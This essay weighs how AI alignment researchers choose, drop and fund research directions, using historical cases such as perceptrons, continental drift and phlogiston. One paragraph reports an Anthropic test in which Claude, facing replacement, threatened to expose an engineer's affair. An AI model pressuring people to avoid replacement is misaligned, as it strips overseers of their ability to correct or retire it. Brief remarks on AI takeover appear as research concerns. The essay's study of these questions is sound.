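He admits that his model does not show that the easy problems are the wrong ones. That depends on how well visible results indicate value, and my example assumed they don't indicate it at all. Suppose instead that solving the hard problem would be worth ten times as much, but a year's work on it is only a twentieth as likely to contribute to a solution. A year on the easy problem then does twice as much good, and researchers who move to it are making the right choice. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay made this argument, writing that much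 of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. The reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people on the MATS training programme.

Leo Gao of OpenAI pointed out that bad incentives produce a lot of poor work in many fields, and that a few people do good work anyway. This is reassuring only if those few can stay in the field. Someone with an excellent idea on the hard topic but no visible result yet is as likely to leave as everyone else in the table.

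Debate is also a doubtful example of an easy topic. A newcomer like Bob could publish small results without facing its main difficulty, obfuscated arguments. But Beth Barnes and Christiano noticed that difficulty despite the visible results, and others tried to overcome it.

### Dai's argument about visible problems

Wei Dai is concerned with a different audience, the company leaders and politicians who decide whether to release an AI. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a problem legible if these people can recognise and understand it. Dai's argument runs as follows:

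1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while they can see that a safety problem remains unsolved.
2. They may well deploy it despite problems that they can't see or don't understand.
3. Solving a visible problem therefore brings deployment forward.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the hidden problems.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may do little good or even cause harm, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as valuable as solving it. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve the legible problems themselves.

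Suppose companies would solve a visible problem in 2032 on their own, or in 2030 with help from outside researchers, and a few theorists will solve a hidden problem in 2031. If companies deploy as soon as they solve the visible problem, the help moves deployment from 2032, when both solutions would exist, to 2030, a year before the hidden problem is solved. But if companies would deploy in 2030 anyway, the help leaves them with one unsolved problem instead of two.

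The argument therefore depends heavily on its first premise. One reader doubted it because the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". In another discussion, someone argued that a company that can't align its current model can't deploy it, and so loses the money it needs to develop the next one. RLHF fits this view, since it made language models usable as products. Leaders probably wait for solutions to problems that would drive customers away, but not to every problem they have heard of.

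Dai also considers a reply, based on Christiano's defence of RLHF, that researchers may have to solve a visible problem before a hidden one. For example, aligning current models could teach researchers what they need to supervise much more capable ones. Dai questions how promising the existing methods for that later step are, and asks whether even less legible problems would be safer to work on.

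If Dai is right, success in drawing attention to a problem may be a good reason for researchers to abandon it. Once leaders understand the problem, further work on it could speed up deployment while other problems stay hidden. Dai advises researchers to change direction at that point instead of carrying on out of habit. A reader objected that people come to understand a problem gradually, and that trying to solve it is often a good way to explain it.

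Researchers sometimes design experiments to persuade people outside the field. Anthropic placed its model Claude in a fictional company, where it learned from emails that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the exercise was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people".

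### Obscure work and worthless work

Several readers asked Dai for examples of hidden problems. Dai published a list of problems that Dai had tried to make legible over the years, some of which had become better understood. One sceptic suggested that important problems may generally be easier to see. If so, Dai's advice would send scarce researchers away from urgent work.

A funder faces a practical version of this objection. Suppose 5 of 100 obscure proposals are valuable, and a reviewer judges each proposal correctly 70% of the time. On average, the reviewer approves 3.5 valuable proposals and 28.5 worthless ones, so only 11% of the approved projects are valuable. If another 100 proposals also include 5 valuable ones, but the reviewer understands them better and is right 90% of the time, 32% of the approved projects are valuable. Even a funder with no prejudice against obscure work would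 do better with the second group.

Ideas are still selected when researchers avoid mainstream standards. People who can't rely on measurements may reward new terminology, impressive mathematics that proves little, or ideas that please a few respected insiders. Vanessa Kosoy described one such risk when she complained that MIRI listened mainly to itself.

### Ngo on what translation lost

In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), Richard Ngo argues that alignment researchers damaged some of their ideas by translating them into the language of machine learning. By "ontology" he means the set of concepts people use to describe a subject. In the older machine-learning ontology, designers gave an agent its goal through a reward function, so even the idea of instructing an AI in plain English did not fit. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening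 to it, did not fit either. Language models made both ideas familiar, and Ngo thinks alignment researchers had the better concepts in both cases.

Ngo's main example of a bad translation is "goal misgeneralisation". Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. During training, fetching the coin and running to the end had earned the same reward. Only the designers' wishes made fetching the coin the correct lesson, though the term suggests that the agent missed a lesson that was correct in itself. Ngo thinks the deeper problem is that "correct generalisation" has no clear definition, and that the new name makes this harder to see.

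Translating the idea into machine-learning terms also had benefits. Researchers can count how often the agent ignores the coin, then change the training levels and count again. Ngo accepts that machine-learning specialists are good at making alignment researchers more precise. He is also less sure of his criticism in the case of Owain Evans, who used machine-learning terms to frame questions about how models use knowledge from their training, and ran useful experiments to study them.

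Ngo is harsher about OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong generalisation, which he considered unpromising from the start because it stayed within machine learning's concepts. One reader remembered the project as an explicit attempt to let machine-learning researchers contribute to alignment, and agreed that it hadn't worked out. Ngo also regrets much of his own effort. His paper *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* was mainly meant to make alignment concepts understandable to machine-learning researchers. A leading machine-learning conference accepted it, but he now considers it much less valuable than he once did.

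### Science, engineering and feedback

In his 2026 history of the field, Ngo argues that alignment researchers also changed their aims. He set aside one instalment, "Conforming to the ML Community", for their attempts to recruit mainstream researchers and the downsides of those attempts. He says they once hoped for a new science of minds, but most now try to improve existing systems step by step. A senior alignment researcher at Anthropic told him that the best way to track the company's progress was to use Claude and see how aligned it was.

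Ngo points out that alignment methods will have to work on systems far more capable than any researchers can test today. The past theories that held up furthest beyond their original evidence, such as Newton's, introduced new concepts, which take a long time to develop and whose value is often hard to judge at first. Machine-learning conferences reward separate, paper-sized results that reviewers can check immediately. He concludes that a field that adopts the conferences' standards will neglect the research most likely to apply to superintelligence.

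The history of machine learning partly supports him. Rif Saurous, a graduate student at MIT from 1997 to 2002, recalls that his laboratory dismissed the idea that neural networks were the way forward. Yann LeCun visited and showed impressive results, but the students could not reproduce them because they lacked his intuition for how to train the networks. They preferred methods that were easier to train and had better mathematical theory, and each advantage seemed to confirm the other. They were wrong about neural networks, but they had not chosen their theory just because it was easy to publish. They sincerely believed that it explained how brains learn.

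The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team replied that Ngo's own recommendations seemed "antithetical to real scientific progress", because they restricted the questions people could ask and passed over simple approaches. He proposed making each generation of AI safe enough to help with the next, which requires, among other things, that no generation succeeds in taking over. Ngo answered that he didn't want to restrict people's questions and welcomed curiosity-driven experiments. But he thought the plan lacked a reliable signal of how close a system was to taking over, so it could appear to be working until it failed.

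They disagree partly about whether feedback from current systems will correct researchers' mistakes in time. It did for sparse autoencoders, once Google DeepMind's team compared them with a simple probe, but MIRI had no comparable test for its private programme. Feedback on the wrong quantity can prolong a mistake, as it did when researchers spent a long time reducing the autoencoders' reconstruction error.

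Readers of Ngo's history also argued about whether science has to come before engineering. One pointed out that people built steam engines more than a century before they had a science of thermodynamics. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research into heat. In that case at least, theorists and engineers needed each other's results, which is a reason to support both.

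### Telling harmful selection from good judgement

Alexander Turner abandoned impact measures even though they had simple tests and published scores, and weak-to-strong generalisation remained a small area despite being legible. Work on heuristic explanations continues, although they are much harder for outsiders to judge. Legibility may therefore affect newcomers' choice of topic more than experienced researchers' decisions to leave one.

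A funder could test whether pressure for results drives people away from hard problems by randomly giving applicants of similar quality either one-year or five-year grants. If those with longer grants chose hard problems more often, and independent experts later judged their work at least as valuable, Wentworth's explanation would look right. If both groups chose the same topics, most researchers probably prefer easier problems for reasons of their own. Comparing researchers with and without secure jobs would be cheaper but less reliable, since the two groups differ in other ways.

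Researchers could also check whether visible results predict lasting ones. Before each new generation of models, they could forecast which safety methods will still work on it. If benchmark scores measure real progress, methods that score well should keep working more often than others. But in 2024 Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they tested closely tracked models' general ability. A better score on such a benchmark may show only that the model has become more capable.

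Ngo chose his examples after seeing how language models turned out, so testing his claim that alignment researchers had better concepts requires a fairer sample. Someone could list every major concept alignment researchers used in 2015, including the forgotten ones, and ask independent judges which of them help explain the systems of 2026. A high proportion would suggest that mainstream researchers rejected good ideas because they were unfamiliar. If only a few help, their scepticism would look more like sound judgement, even though they were wrong about those few.

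## Premature abandonment in the history of science

Scientists abandon an idea prematurely if the evidence they had at the time justified continuing some work on it. An idea's later success alone does not show that it was dropped too early, because new tools or evidence can revive an idea that people had good reason to drop. For example, a biologist who gave up in 1900 on seeing viruses through a light microscope was right to stop, even though electron microscopes made viruses visible in the late 1930s.

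The definition is about working on an idea, which Laudan called pursuit, so it doesn't require anyone to have believed the idea. Like Musgrave's version of Lakatos's advice, it applies more easily to a community than to a person, because abandoning an idea may become a mistake only when the last few researchers leave.

### Neural networks after "Perceptrons"

In 1958 the US Office of Naval Research presented the perceptron to the press. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed this machine, which learned to classify images. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the first version. A "retina" of 400 sensors sent signals to 512 association units, each connected to at most 40 sensors. An output unit multiplied the signal from each association unit by a weight, added up the results, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. Training changed only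 these weights. Rosenblatt proved that if at least one set of weights gave the right answers, training would find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

For some tasks, no such weights exist. The simplest is exclusive-or, in which a unit with two inputs should fire if exactly one of them is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, this requires:

- 0 ≤ θ, so that it stays off when both inputs are off;
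- w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ, so that it fires when either input is on alone;
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, so that it stays off when both are on.

The second condition makes w₁ + w₂ greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the third condition cannot hold. Adding one "hidden" unit solves the problem. If that unit fires only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the total, input weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5 give the right answer for every combination of inputs.

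Researchers knew this by 1961, but they had not found a way to train a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights. Rosenblatt's group and two others had tried.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) extended the negative results to whole images. They proved, for example, that a perceptron can compute whether the number of dark points is odd only if at least one association unit receives signals from the entire retina. They also showed that a perceptron cannot compute whether a figure is all in one piece if each association unit receives signals from only a small area. One counterexample is a long figure in two pieces. A change at either end would join the pieces, but making both changes would leave the figure in two pieces. No association unit receives signals from both ends, so each change adds the same amount to the perceptron's total whether or not the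 other is made. The perceptron can classify the joined figures correctly only if either change alone raises the total above the threshold. Both changes together then raise it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as one piece.

These theorems applied to perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights and restricted association units. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about networks with more layers, and called testing this judgement an important research problem. Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people, like these perceptrons, can't tell at a glance whether a large number of dots is odd or even. He thought Minsky and Papert had mistaken a first step for the finished design.

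Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* cannot have started the decline in neural network research, because two of the three main American groups had changed direction by the mid-1960s. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford was applying its methods to antennas and signal filters. The group at the Stanford Research Institute had turned to a robot, and spent up to two years persuading a military funding agency, where some people disliked perceptrons, to fund it. But Minsky had argued against perceptrons in public since the late 1950s, and he and Papert later said that competition for money was one of their motives. Papert wrote that "funding and research energy were being dissipated" on misleading projects. The Open University notes that the US government also cut its funding for almost every other kind of AI around that time.

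Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examines how the book *Perceptrons* came to be remembered as decisive against neural networks. He attributes this to the rise of symbolic AI, which programs computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and to its proponents' control over resources. In his earlier thesis, he argues that the technical merits of one side can't explain why it wins, because the merits are what the two sides are arguing about. This goes too far, because his own evidence shows that several capable groups had tried and failed to train multilayer networks, which was a good reason to doubt the approach whoever controlled the resources.

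Backpropagation supplied the missing training method. It replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the network's error. Researchers can then use calculus to find which way to adjust each weight, even in the early layers. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams drew wide attention to the method in 1986. The mathematics it needed was already available in 1969, so at least a few people had good reason to keep looking for it. Rosenblatt kept looking until his death in 1971, and some others worked on neural networks throughout the 1970s.

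Finding a method for training multilayer networks sooner might not have helped much in practice, because of the slow hardware that Hooker describes. Funders were therefore probably right not to pay for ever larger perceptrons, but the near-disappearance of research on multilayer training was premature.

### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and some rock formations on one side continue on the other. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that could hardly have swum the Atlantic, occur in both southern Africa and Brazil. About 300 million years ago, glaciers left debris in places that are now hot, including India, which makes sense if these places were then together near the South Pole. Most geologists explained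 the fossils with land bridges that had later sunk. Wegener replied that continental rock is lighter than the rock beneath the oceans, so a land bridge would not sink.

Wegener could not explain what moved the continents. He suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these were far too weak. Tidal forces strong enough to move continents would have stopped the Earth turning within a year. Wegener's direct measurements were also wrong. He thought Greenland was moving by more than ten metres a year, hundreds of times too fast.

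In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested a better mechanism, in which heat from radioactive decay makes the solid rock beneath the continents flow very slowly and carry them along, but nobody could test it at the time. The historian Naomi Oreskes doubts that geologists rejected continental drift mainly because it lacked a mechanism, since they had accepted ice ages before agreeing on the cause. By her account, American geologists objected more to Wegener's method. They thought a scientist should weigh several hypotheses against the evidence, and he seemed to be arguing for a favourite.

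Some geologists kept working on continental drift, especially in the southern hemisphere, where much of the evidence was. Alexander du Toit of South Africa compared South African and South American rocks in the field and published a book supporting drift in 1937. In the 1950s physicists began to measure the magnetism of old rocks, which records the direction of the magnetic pole when the rocks formed. Rocks from Europe and North America gave different histories of the pole's position, but the histories agreed if the Atlantic had once been closed.

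In the early 1960s Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews saw in 1963 how to test this. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and cooling lava records the field's direction, so the sea floor should have matching magnetic stripes on either side of a ridge. If the floor moves two centimetres a year, the last reversal, about 780,000 years ago, should appear about 16 kilometres from the ridge. Surveys had found these stripes by 1966, and within a few years most geologists accepted that continents move.

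Geologists still disagreed about the driving force. But Jeffreys's objection no longer mattered much, because continents did not have to push through the sea floor but moved with it as parts of the same plates.

The decisive evidence for continental drift came from instruments and ocean surveys that did not exist in 1930, so geologists were right not to accept the theory then. But fossils and glacial debris already justified looking for more evidence, so it was a mistake to dismiss drift as unworthy of study.

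### Phlogiston

Neural networks and continental drift both later succeeded. More surprisingly, the philosopher Hasok Chang argues in *Is Water H₂O?* (2012) that chemists also dropped phlogiston too early. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that flammable materials contain phlogiston and release it when they burn. They thought a metal consisted of phlogiston and a calx, which we now call an oxide. Heating the metal in air would drive off the phlogiston and leave the calx, and heating the calx with charcoal, which was rich in phlogiston, would restore the metal. Antoine Lavoisier argued instead that the metal takes up oxygen to become a calx, and that charcoal removes the oxygen.

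Chang points out that Lavoisier was wrong about a good deal too. He believed that heat was a weightless fluid and that all acids contain oxygen, which hydrochloric acid does not. Phlogiston also explained why metals resemble one another, since they all contained it, whereas Lavoisier had no explanation for this. Chang thinks chemists should have kept both theories. Chemists who used phlogiston might have studied chemical energy and electron transfer sooner, because a metal does lose something, its outer electrons, when it combines with oxygen.

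The best-known objection is that metals get heavier when they turn into calx, which is odd if they are losing phlogiston. Chang replies that weight was less important to the older chemists, and that Lavoisier's own fluid of heat weighed nothing. The calx of mercury was harder to explain, because it turns back into mercury when heated without charcoal and so had no obvious source of phlogiston. The philosophers Geoffrey Blumenthal and James Ladyman argue that attempts to solve such problems produced many conflicting versions of the theory, and that chemists abandoned it for good reasons.

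Comparing phlogiston to electrons also depends on hindsight. Electrons are present in calx and oxygen too, and nobody in 1790 could have known which part of the theory would later look right. Chang shows that the choice was less one-sided than textbooks suggest, but his claim that keeping phlogiston would have sped up later discoveries is counterfactual.

### Discoveries that nobody can use yet

In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues showed that DNA from one strain of bacteria could permanently change another, which implied that genes are made of DNA. Geneticists knew about the result but did little with it for eight years. In his 1972 article *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent called such a discovery premature, meaning that "its implications cannot be connected by a series of simple logical steps" to generally accepted knowledge.

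Most biologists thought DNA monotonously repeated the same four units and so could not carry hereditary information. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the units vary between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80% of its DNA enters the cell and at least 80% of its protein stays outside. Geneticists changed their minds within months.

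Others disputed Stent's account. Wyatt argued in 1975 that the reasons for the neglect were purely technical, according to *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025). The geneticist Joshua Lederberg answered Stent in *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity'*, which *Scientific American* did not publish.

If Stent was right, scientists can neglect a premature discovery without abandoning it prematurely, because they may have no useful way to pursue it. Michael Polanyi defended the rejection of his own theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, which he published between 1914 and 1916. Other scientists rejected it because it conflicted with the understanding of electrical forces at the time, and they rediscovered it only in the 1950s. Polanyi thought they had been right to presume that evidence against the accepted view was false or irrelevant, although the presumption would sometimes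 be mistaken.

Stent also applied his criterion to a claim that was still unresolved. In the 1960s some psychologists reported that they could transfer a memory by injecting an untrained animal with an extract from a trained one. Few neurophysiologists tried to check this, because nothing they knew about the brain could explain such an effect. Nobody has since vindicated the claim, and few people remember it.

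### How often recognition comes late

Researchers can use citation records to look for late recognition without choosing famous cases. In *Sleeping Beauties in science*, van Raan (2004) searched about 20 million articles published since 1980 for "sleeping beauties", papers that others hardly cite for years and then cite often. The most extreme one he found was a 1986 physics paper on supergravity that only its author cited for ten years. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) followed only papers published in 1980. The table compares the two counts.

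| Study | Papers | Definition of late recognition | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Raan | About 1 million from 1988 | At most one citation a year for ten years, then more than 20 in the next four years | 48, or 1 in 21,000 |
| Glänzel and Garfield | 450,000 from 1980 | Rarely cited for five years, then highly cited over the next 15 | 60, or 1 in 7,500 |

The counts depend heavily on the definitions. With looser ones, van Raan could find between 100 and 1,000 cases among a year's million papers.

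Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided choosing a cut-off. They studied 22 million papers from more than a century and gave each a "beauty coefficient". This compares a paper's citations with a straight line from its first year to its best year:

B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t),

where c_t is the number of citations in year t, ℓ_t is the height of the line that year, and the sum runs up to the best year. Suppose nobody cites a paper until its tenth year, when it gets 20 citations. The line rises by 2 a year, so B is 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. If its citations had risen steadily to 20, B would be 0. The values formed a continuous range, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Ke and colleagues therefore concluded that late recognition is not exceptional, but most papers still had low scores.

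A high score doesn't show that scientists made a mistake. A 1958 paper on a method for making graphite oxide has one of the highest scores. The method became popular around 2007, soon after physicists had isolated graphene and given chemists a new reason to use it. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines, so scientists in the original field may have been right that a paper was of little use to them. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics also scores highly, with an awakening in 1994, although physicists had argued about it for decades before then. *A mathematical theory of citing* describes a simulation in which scientists choose citations partly at random, which produces some sleeping beauties by chance.

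The famous cases of neglect are also misleading because people remember scientists like Wegener for having been right, and historians have much less reason to write about theories that deserved rejection. Van Raan told the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP that most unnoticed papers will remain unnoticed "simply because they are not interesting".

The 1980 figures allow a rough estimate of how often a neglected paper later succeeds. The relevant comparison for the 60 late successes is the number of papers that were rarely cited at first, rather than all 450,000. If half of the papers were rarely cited at first, about 1 in 3,750 of them recovered, and if only a tenth were, about 1 in 750 did. In either case, early neglect was a good guide to a paper's later influence.

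No such figure exists for whole lines of research. Nobody has made a complete list of abandoned research programmes and followed them up, and counting revivals would also miss any good idea that nobody took up again. A programme that employed a dozen people for ten years had probably passed more tests than an average paper, so its chance of revival may be much higher.

### How a community should divide its effort

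Even if most abandoned ideas deserve to be abandoned, a research community may gain by keeping a few people on ideas that are unlikely to work. The philosopher Philip Kitcher analysed this choice in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990). Suppose ten chemists can use either of two methods to solve a problem. If all ten used method A, they would have an 80% chance of succeeding. If only seven used it, they would have a 79% chance, and the other three would have a 35% chance with method B. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works when the group splits up is 1 − 0.21 × 0.65 ≈ 86%.

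If all ten chemists want only to use the method most likely to succeed, they will all choose A. But if each successful method earns a prize that its users share equally, some will have a reason to choose B. With everyone on A, each chemist can expect 8% of a prize. A chemist who switches to B and has a 20% chance of succeeding alone can expect 20%. Others will switch until the advantage disappears. With seven on A and three on B, each can expect between 11% and 12%. *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a set of lecture slides, summarises Kitcher's conclusion that scientists who want fame may produce better science than those who want only the truth.

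Kitcher's chemists know each method's chances of success in advance. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) models scientists who have to learn those chances, and finds that sharing results less widely can make a group more reliable.

Three researchers know that an old method works half the time. A new method works 60% of the time, but they don't know whether its success rate is 60% or 40%. Each starts 60% confident that the new method is better, tries it once per round, and returns to the old one when the odds that the new one is better fall to even. Those odds start at 1.5 to 1. Each success multiplies them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5, so a researcher gives up as soon as failures outnumber successes by one. Using the old method provides no information about the new one, so researchers who give up don't discover their mistake on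 their own.

A researcher working alone has a two-thirds chance (0.4/0.6) of eventually giving up on the better method. If the three work separately and compare results only after a long time, the group loses that method only if all of them have given up on it, which has a probability of (2/3)³, or about 30%. Otherwise, someone has a long record of success that persuades the rest.

If they instead pool their results after every round, two failures in the first three trials are enough to make everyone stop, which happens 35% of the time. They eventually give up 54% of the time. Bad luck that would have discouraged one or two researchers now discourages all three.

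Zollman later gave the example of Eddy Palmer, an American physician who reported in 1954 that he had found no bacteria in more than a thousand stomach samples. Most doctors then gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. But Palmer had used a stain that did not show the bacteria well. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea only in the 1980s.

The advantage of slower sharing depends on how hard it is to tell the options apart. If the new method in the example worked 90% of the time, and the researchers thought the alternative was 10%, the group would lose the new method in about 3% of cases with immediate sharing and 0.1% without it. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) tested this systematically in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* In Zollman's simulations, one option worked 50% of the time and the other 50.1%. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the second figure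 to 51%, in groups of ten with each member running 1,000 trials per round, the advantage fell below two percentage points, and at 52.5% it disappeared.

Larger groups also gained little from restricting communication, and they took much longer to reach the better option. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, full sharing led to the better option in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. When each researcher heard from only two neighbours, the group always reached the better option but took 1,977 rounds.

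Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better ways to protect a promising option than hiding data. Some researchers can stubbornly keep testing it, or everyone can demand more evidence before giving it up. Zollman also found that strong initial opinions help, but he warned that combining them with restricted communication makes disagreement "too stable" (quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*), so the group may never agree on the better option. In the case of ulcers, doctors already had Palmer's data, and a second study with a different stain could have corrected it.

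## Which abandonments look sound

Whether dropping an idea was a sound decision depends only on what people knew at the time. How the decision turned out is a separate question, to be judged with everything they have learned since. Suppose a funder drops ten unrelated ideas, each with a 5% chance of eventually working. All ten decisions may be sensible, but there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ideas later works and makes the funder look foolish.

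Judging whether people were right to abandon an idea includes judging what they had reason to expect at the time. MIRI's leaders stopped their 2017 programme partly because they thought dangerous AI would arrive before it could succeed, so a fair verdict depends on whether that forecast was reasonable in 2020. It also depends on who made the decision, because one researcher may be right to leave an idea that the field as a whole should keep pursuing, as in Kitcher's example of the ten chemists.

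### When to keep a few people on a doubtful idea

A funder can compare the cost of a small team with two possible benefits. The team may solve the problem. Or new tools may make the idea promising again, in which case the field can expand an existing team instead of starting from nothing. It is worth keeping the team if

pV + qR > C,

where

- p is the chance that the team finds a solution;
- V is the value of a solution;
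- q is the chance that the idea becomes promising again;
- R is the extra cost of restarting from nothing, including the harm done by the delay;
- C is the cost of the team, including what its members could have achieved elsewhere.

Suppose a researcher costs $300,000 a year, a solution is worth $500 million, and the idea has a 10% chance of reviving within five years. The table shows the result for three situations, in millions of dollars.

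| | Three researchers | Twelve researchers | Three researchers, idea well documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a solution × its value | 0.5% × 500 = 2.5 | 1% × 500 = 5 | 0.5% × 500 = 2.5 |
| Chance of revival × restart cost | 10% × 40 = 4 | 10% × 40 = 4 | 10% × 10 = 1 |
| Cost over five years | 4.5 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Net benefit | 2 | −9 | −1 |

The funder should keep three people on the idea rather than twelve, because most of the benefit comes from having at least one person who still understands it. If the last researchers have written down what they tried and why it failed, restarting the work costs less, so the funder can close the team and may save several years of salaries.

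### The dispute over agent foundations

People disagree most about whether the field was right to neglect agent foundations. For this kind of theory, p is the product of the chances that a simple theory of intelligent agents exists, that a small group can find it in time, and that it applies to the AI systems that companies build.

Richard Ngo argued in 2026 that people are bad at estimating the first of these. Before Newton, almost anyone would have said motion was too complicated for a law as short as F = ma, and before Darwin they would have said the same about life. The best theories simplify the world more than anyone thought possible, so a subject nobody understands yet looks just like one that is truly messy. Ngo accepts that some subjects have stayed messy. Another participant in the discussion added that hardly anyone apart from MIRI and a few academics has looked for a simplifying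 theory of intelligence, whereas enormous effort has gone into improving neural networks.

However, Newton and Darwin are a biased sample because they are famous successes. One critic told Ngo that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those in physics, so any simple theory of it will need wildly unrealistic assumptions. The critic thought studying human intelligence more closely would be more relevant.

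An early contributor to agent foundations found the main result behind a paper on how programs that can read each other's code can use Löb's theorem to cooperate. He called the field "extremely fun" but did not think it had much connection to the AI systems now in development. His opinion is more persuasive because he had little to gain by saying so. Ngo now works on agent foundations and so has an interest in defending it, but he was dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety.

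Another difficulty with agent foundations is how long it could take. In another discussion, a researcher compared alignment to getting to the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In this analogy, agent foundations is like the work of mathematicians following their curiosity, which would eventually lead to the calculus needed for the journey, but only after a very long time. The same researcher considered most current alignment research even less relevant, and thought a healthy field should include some agent foundations work.

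The value of success is also uncertain, because a deep theory of intelligence could help companies build more powerful AI. A reader asked what discovery in agent foundations would help alignment without also helping those companies. Ngo acknowledged a deep gap in his argument, though he still thinks such work helps alignment more. He also pointed out that if MIRI's plan failed because its theorists found nothing, the world would be much as it was.

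The next table gives invented figures for a sceptic and a supporter who are deciding whether to fund ten theorists for five years, at a cost of $15 million. Both value a solution at $10 billion.

| | Sceptic | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| A simple theory exists | 5% | 30% |
| Ten people find it in five years, if it exists | 2% | 5% |
| It applies to the AI that companies build | 20% | 50% |
| Overall chance of success | 0.02% | 0.75% |
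| Expected value | $2 million | $75 million |

No single estimate differs by more than a factor of six, but together they make the expected values differ by a factor of almost 40. The supporter would fund all ten theorists and the sceptic would not. But if the sceptic also sees a 10% chance that theory revives, and thinks a restart would cost an extra $50 million, keeping a team saves an expected $5 million. Three theorists cost only $4.5 million, so on these figures even the sceptic should fund that many to keep the field alive.

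MIRI's decision to close its agent foundations team in 2024 followed from its leaders' forecast that such work would be too slow. The rest of the field is harder to defend, since it left some of the team's members without salaries. Employing ten theorists would have cost $3 million a year, less than 3% of the grants made for AI safety in 2024.

Ngo makes a stronger charge about 2016, when Open Philanthropy gave MIRI only $500,000. He argues that MIRI had recognised the danger from advanced AI years before almost anyone else, and that this was strong evidence it understood the problem deeply. He rightly relies only on what a funder could have known at the time. But Wei Dai replied that MIRI had also spent years planning to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team, which Dai considers a serious strategic mistake. MIRI's foresight was a good reason to listen to its warnings, but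 a weaker reason to expect its mathematics to solve the problem.

### The return of theory in 2026

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus founded Sequent in June 2026 and later renamed it Resolution. Timaeus applies singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn and generalise, to alignment. Its head of research, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to do this work. He and Geoffrey Irving were both on the founding team. The founders planned to hire 40–80 staff and raise $100–150 million, then raise at least ten times as much if the early research went well.

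Sequent's founders say that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. They think researchers who join a company to try something different find it hard to resist urgent work on current models. The founders were raising money for an alternative, so they had a reason to describe the companies' work unfavourably. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported their criticism without disputing it. In *Import AI 461*, he wrote that organisations like Sequent improve the chances of finding better alignment methods and can raise the alarm if a company does something dangerous.

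Resolution's areas of interest include debate, heuristic arguments, amplification and agent foundations. Its founders don't know of any approach that is very likely to succeed by itself. Paul Christiano similarly gave no current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence in an interview (Patel, 2026).

The founders want to prove that a training method such as debate would make unsafe behaviour sufficiently rare, given enough training and data and certain assumptions about how the system learns. They would then try to bring real training as close as possible to those assumptions. They do not expect to prove that a neural network is safe. They also expect some ideas from agent foundations to be useful for language models. This would answer the early contributor's complaint, but they have not said which ideas.

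Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the agreement took six weeks from the first conversation. Resolution will receive $108 million in any case, and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is its only funder so far. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution was approaching 30 staff within a couple of months. The money and staff are evidence that theory has become fashionable with its largest funder, but not that the research is working.

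Theorists disagree about its prospects. gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) of a debate held in August records Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that institutions like today's cannot align superintelligence. Irving strongly disagreed. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), another new non-profit, hopes to find exact definitions and methods with guarantees for AI safety, as cryptographers did for secrecy. It treats impossibility results as useful because they may show that a problem needs reformulating.

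### Whether AI makes old ideas cheaper to pursue

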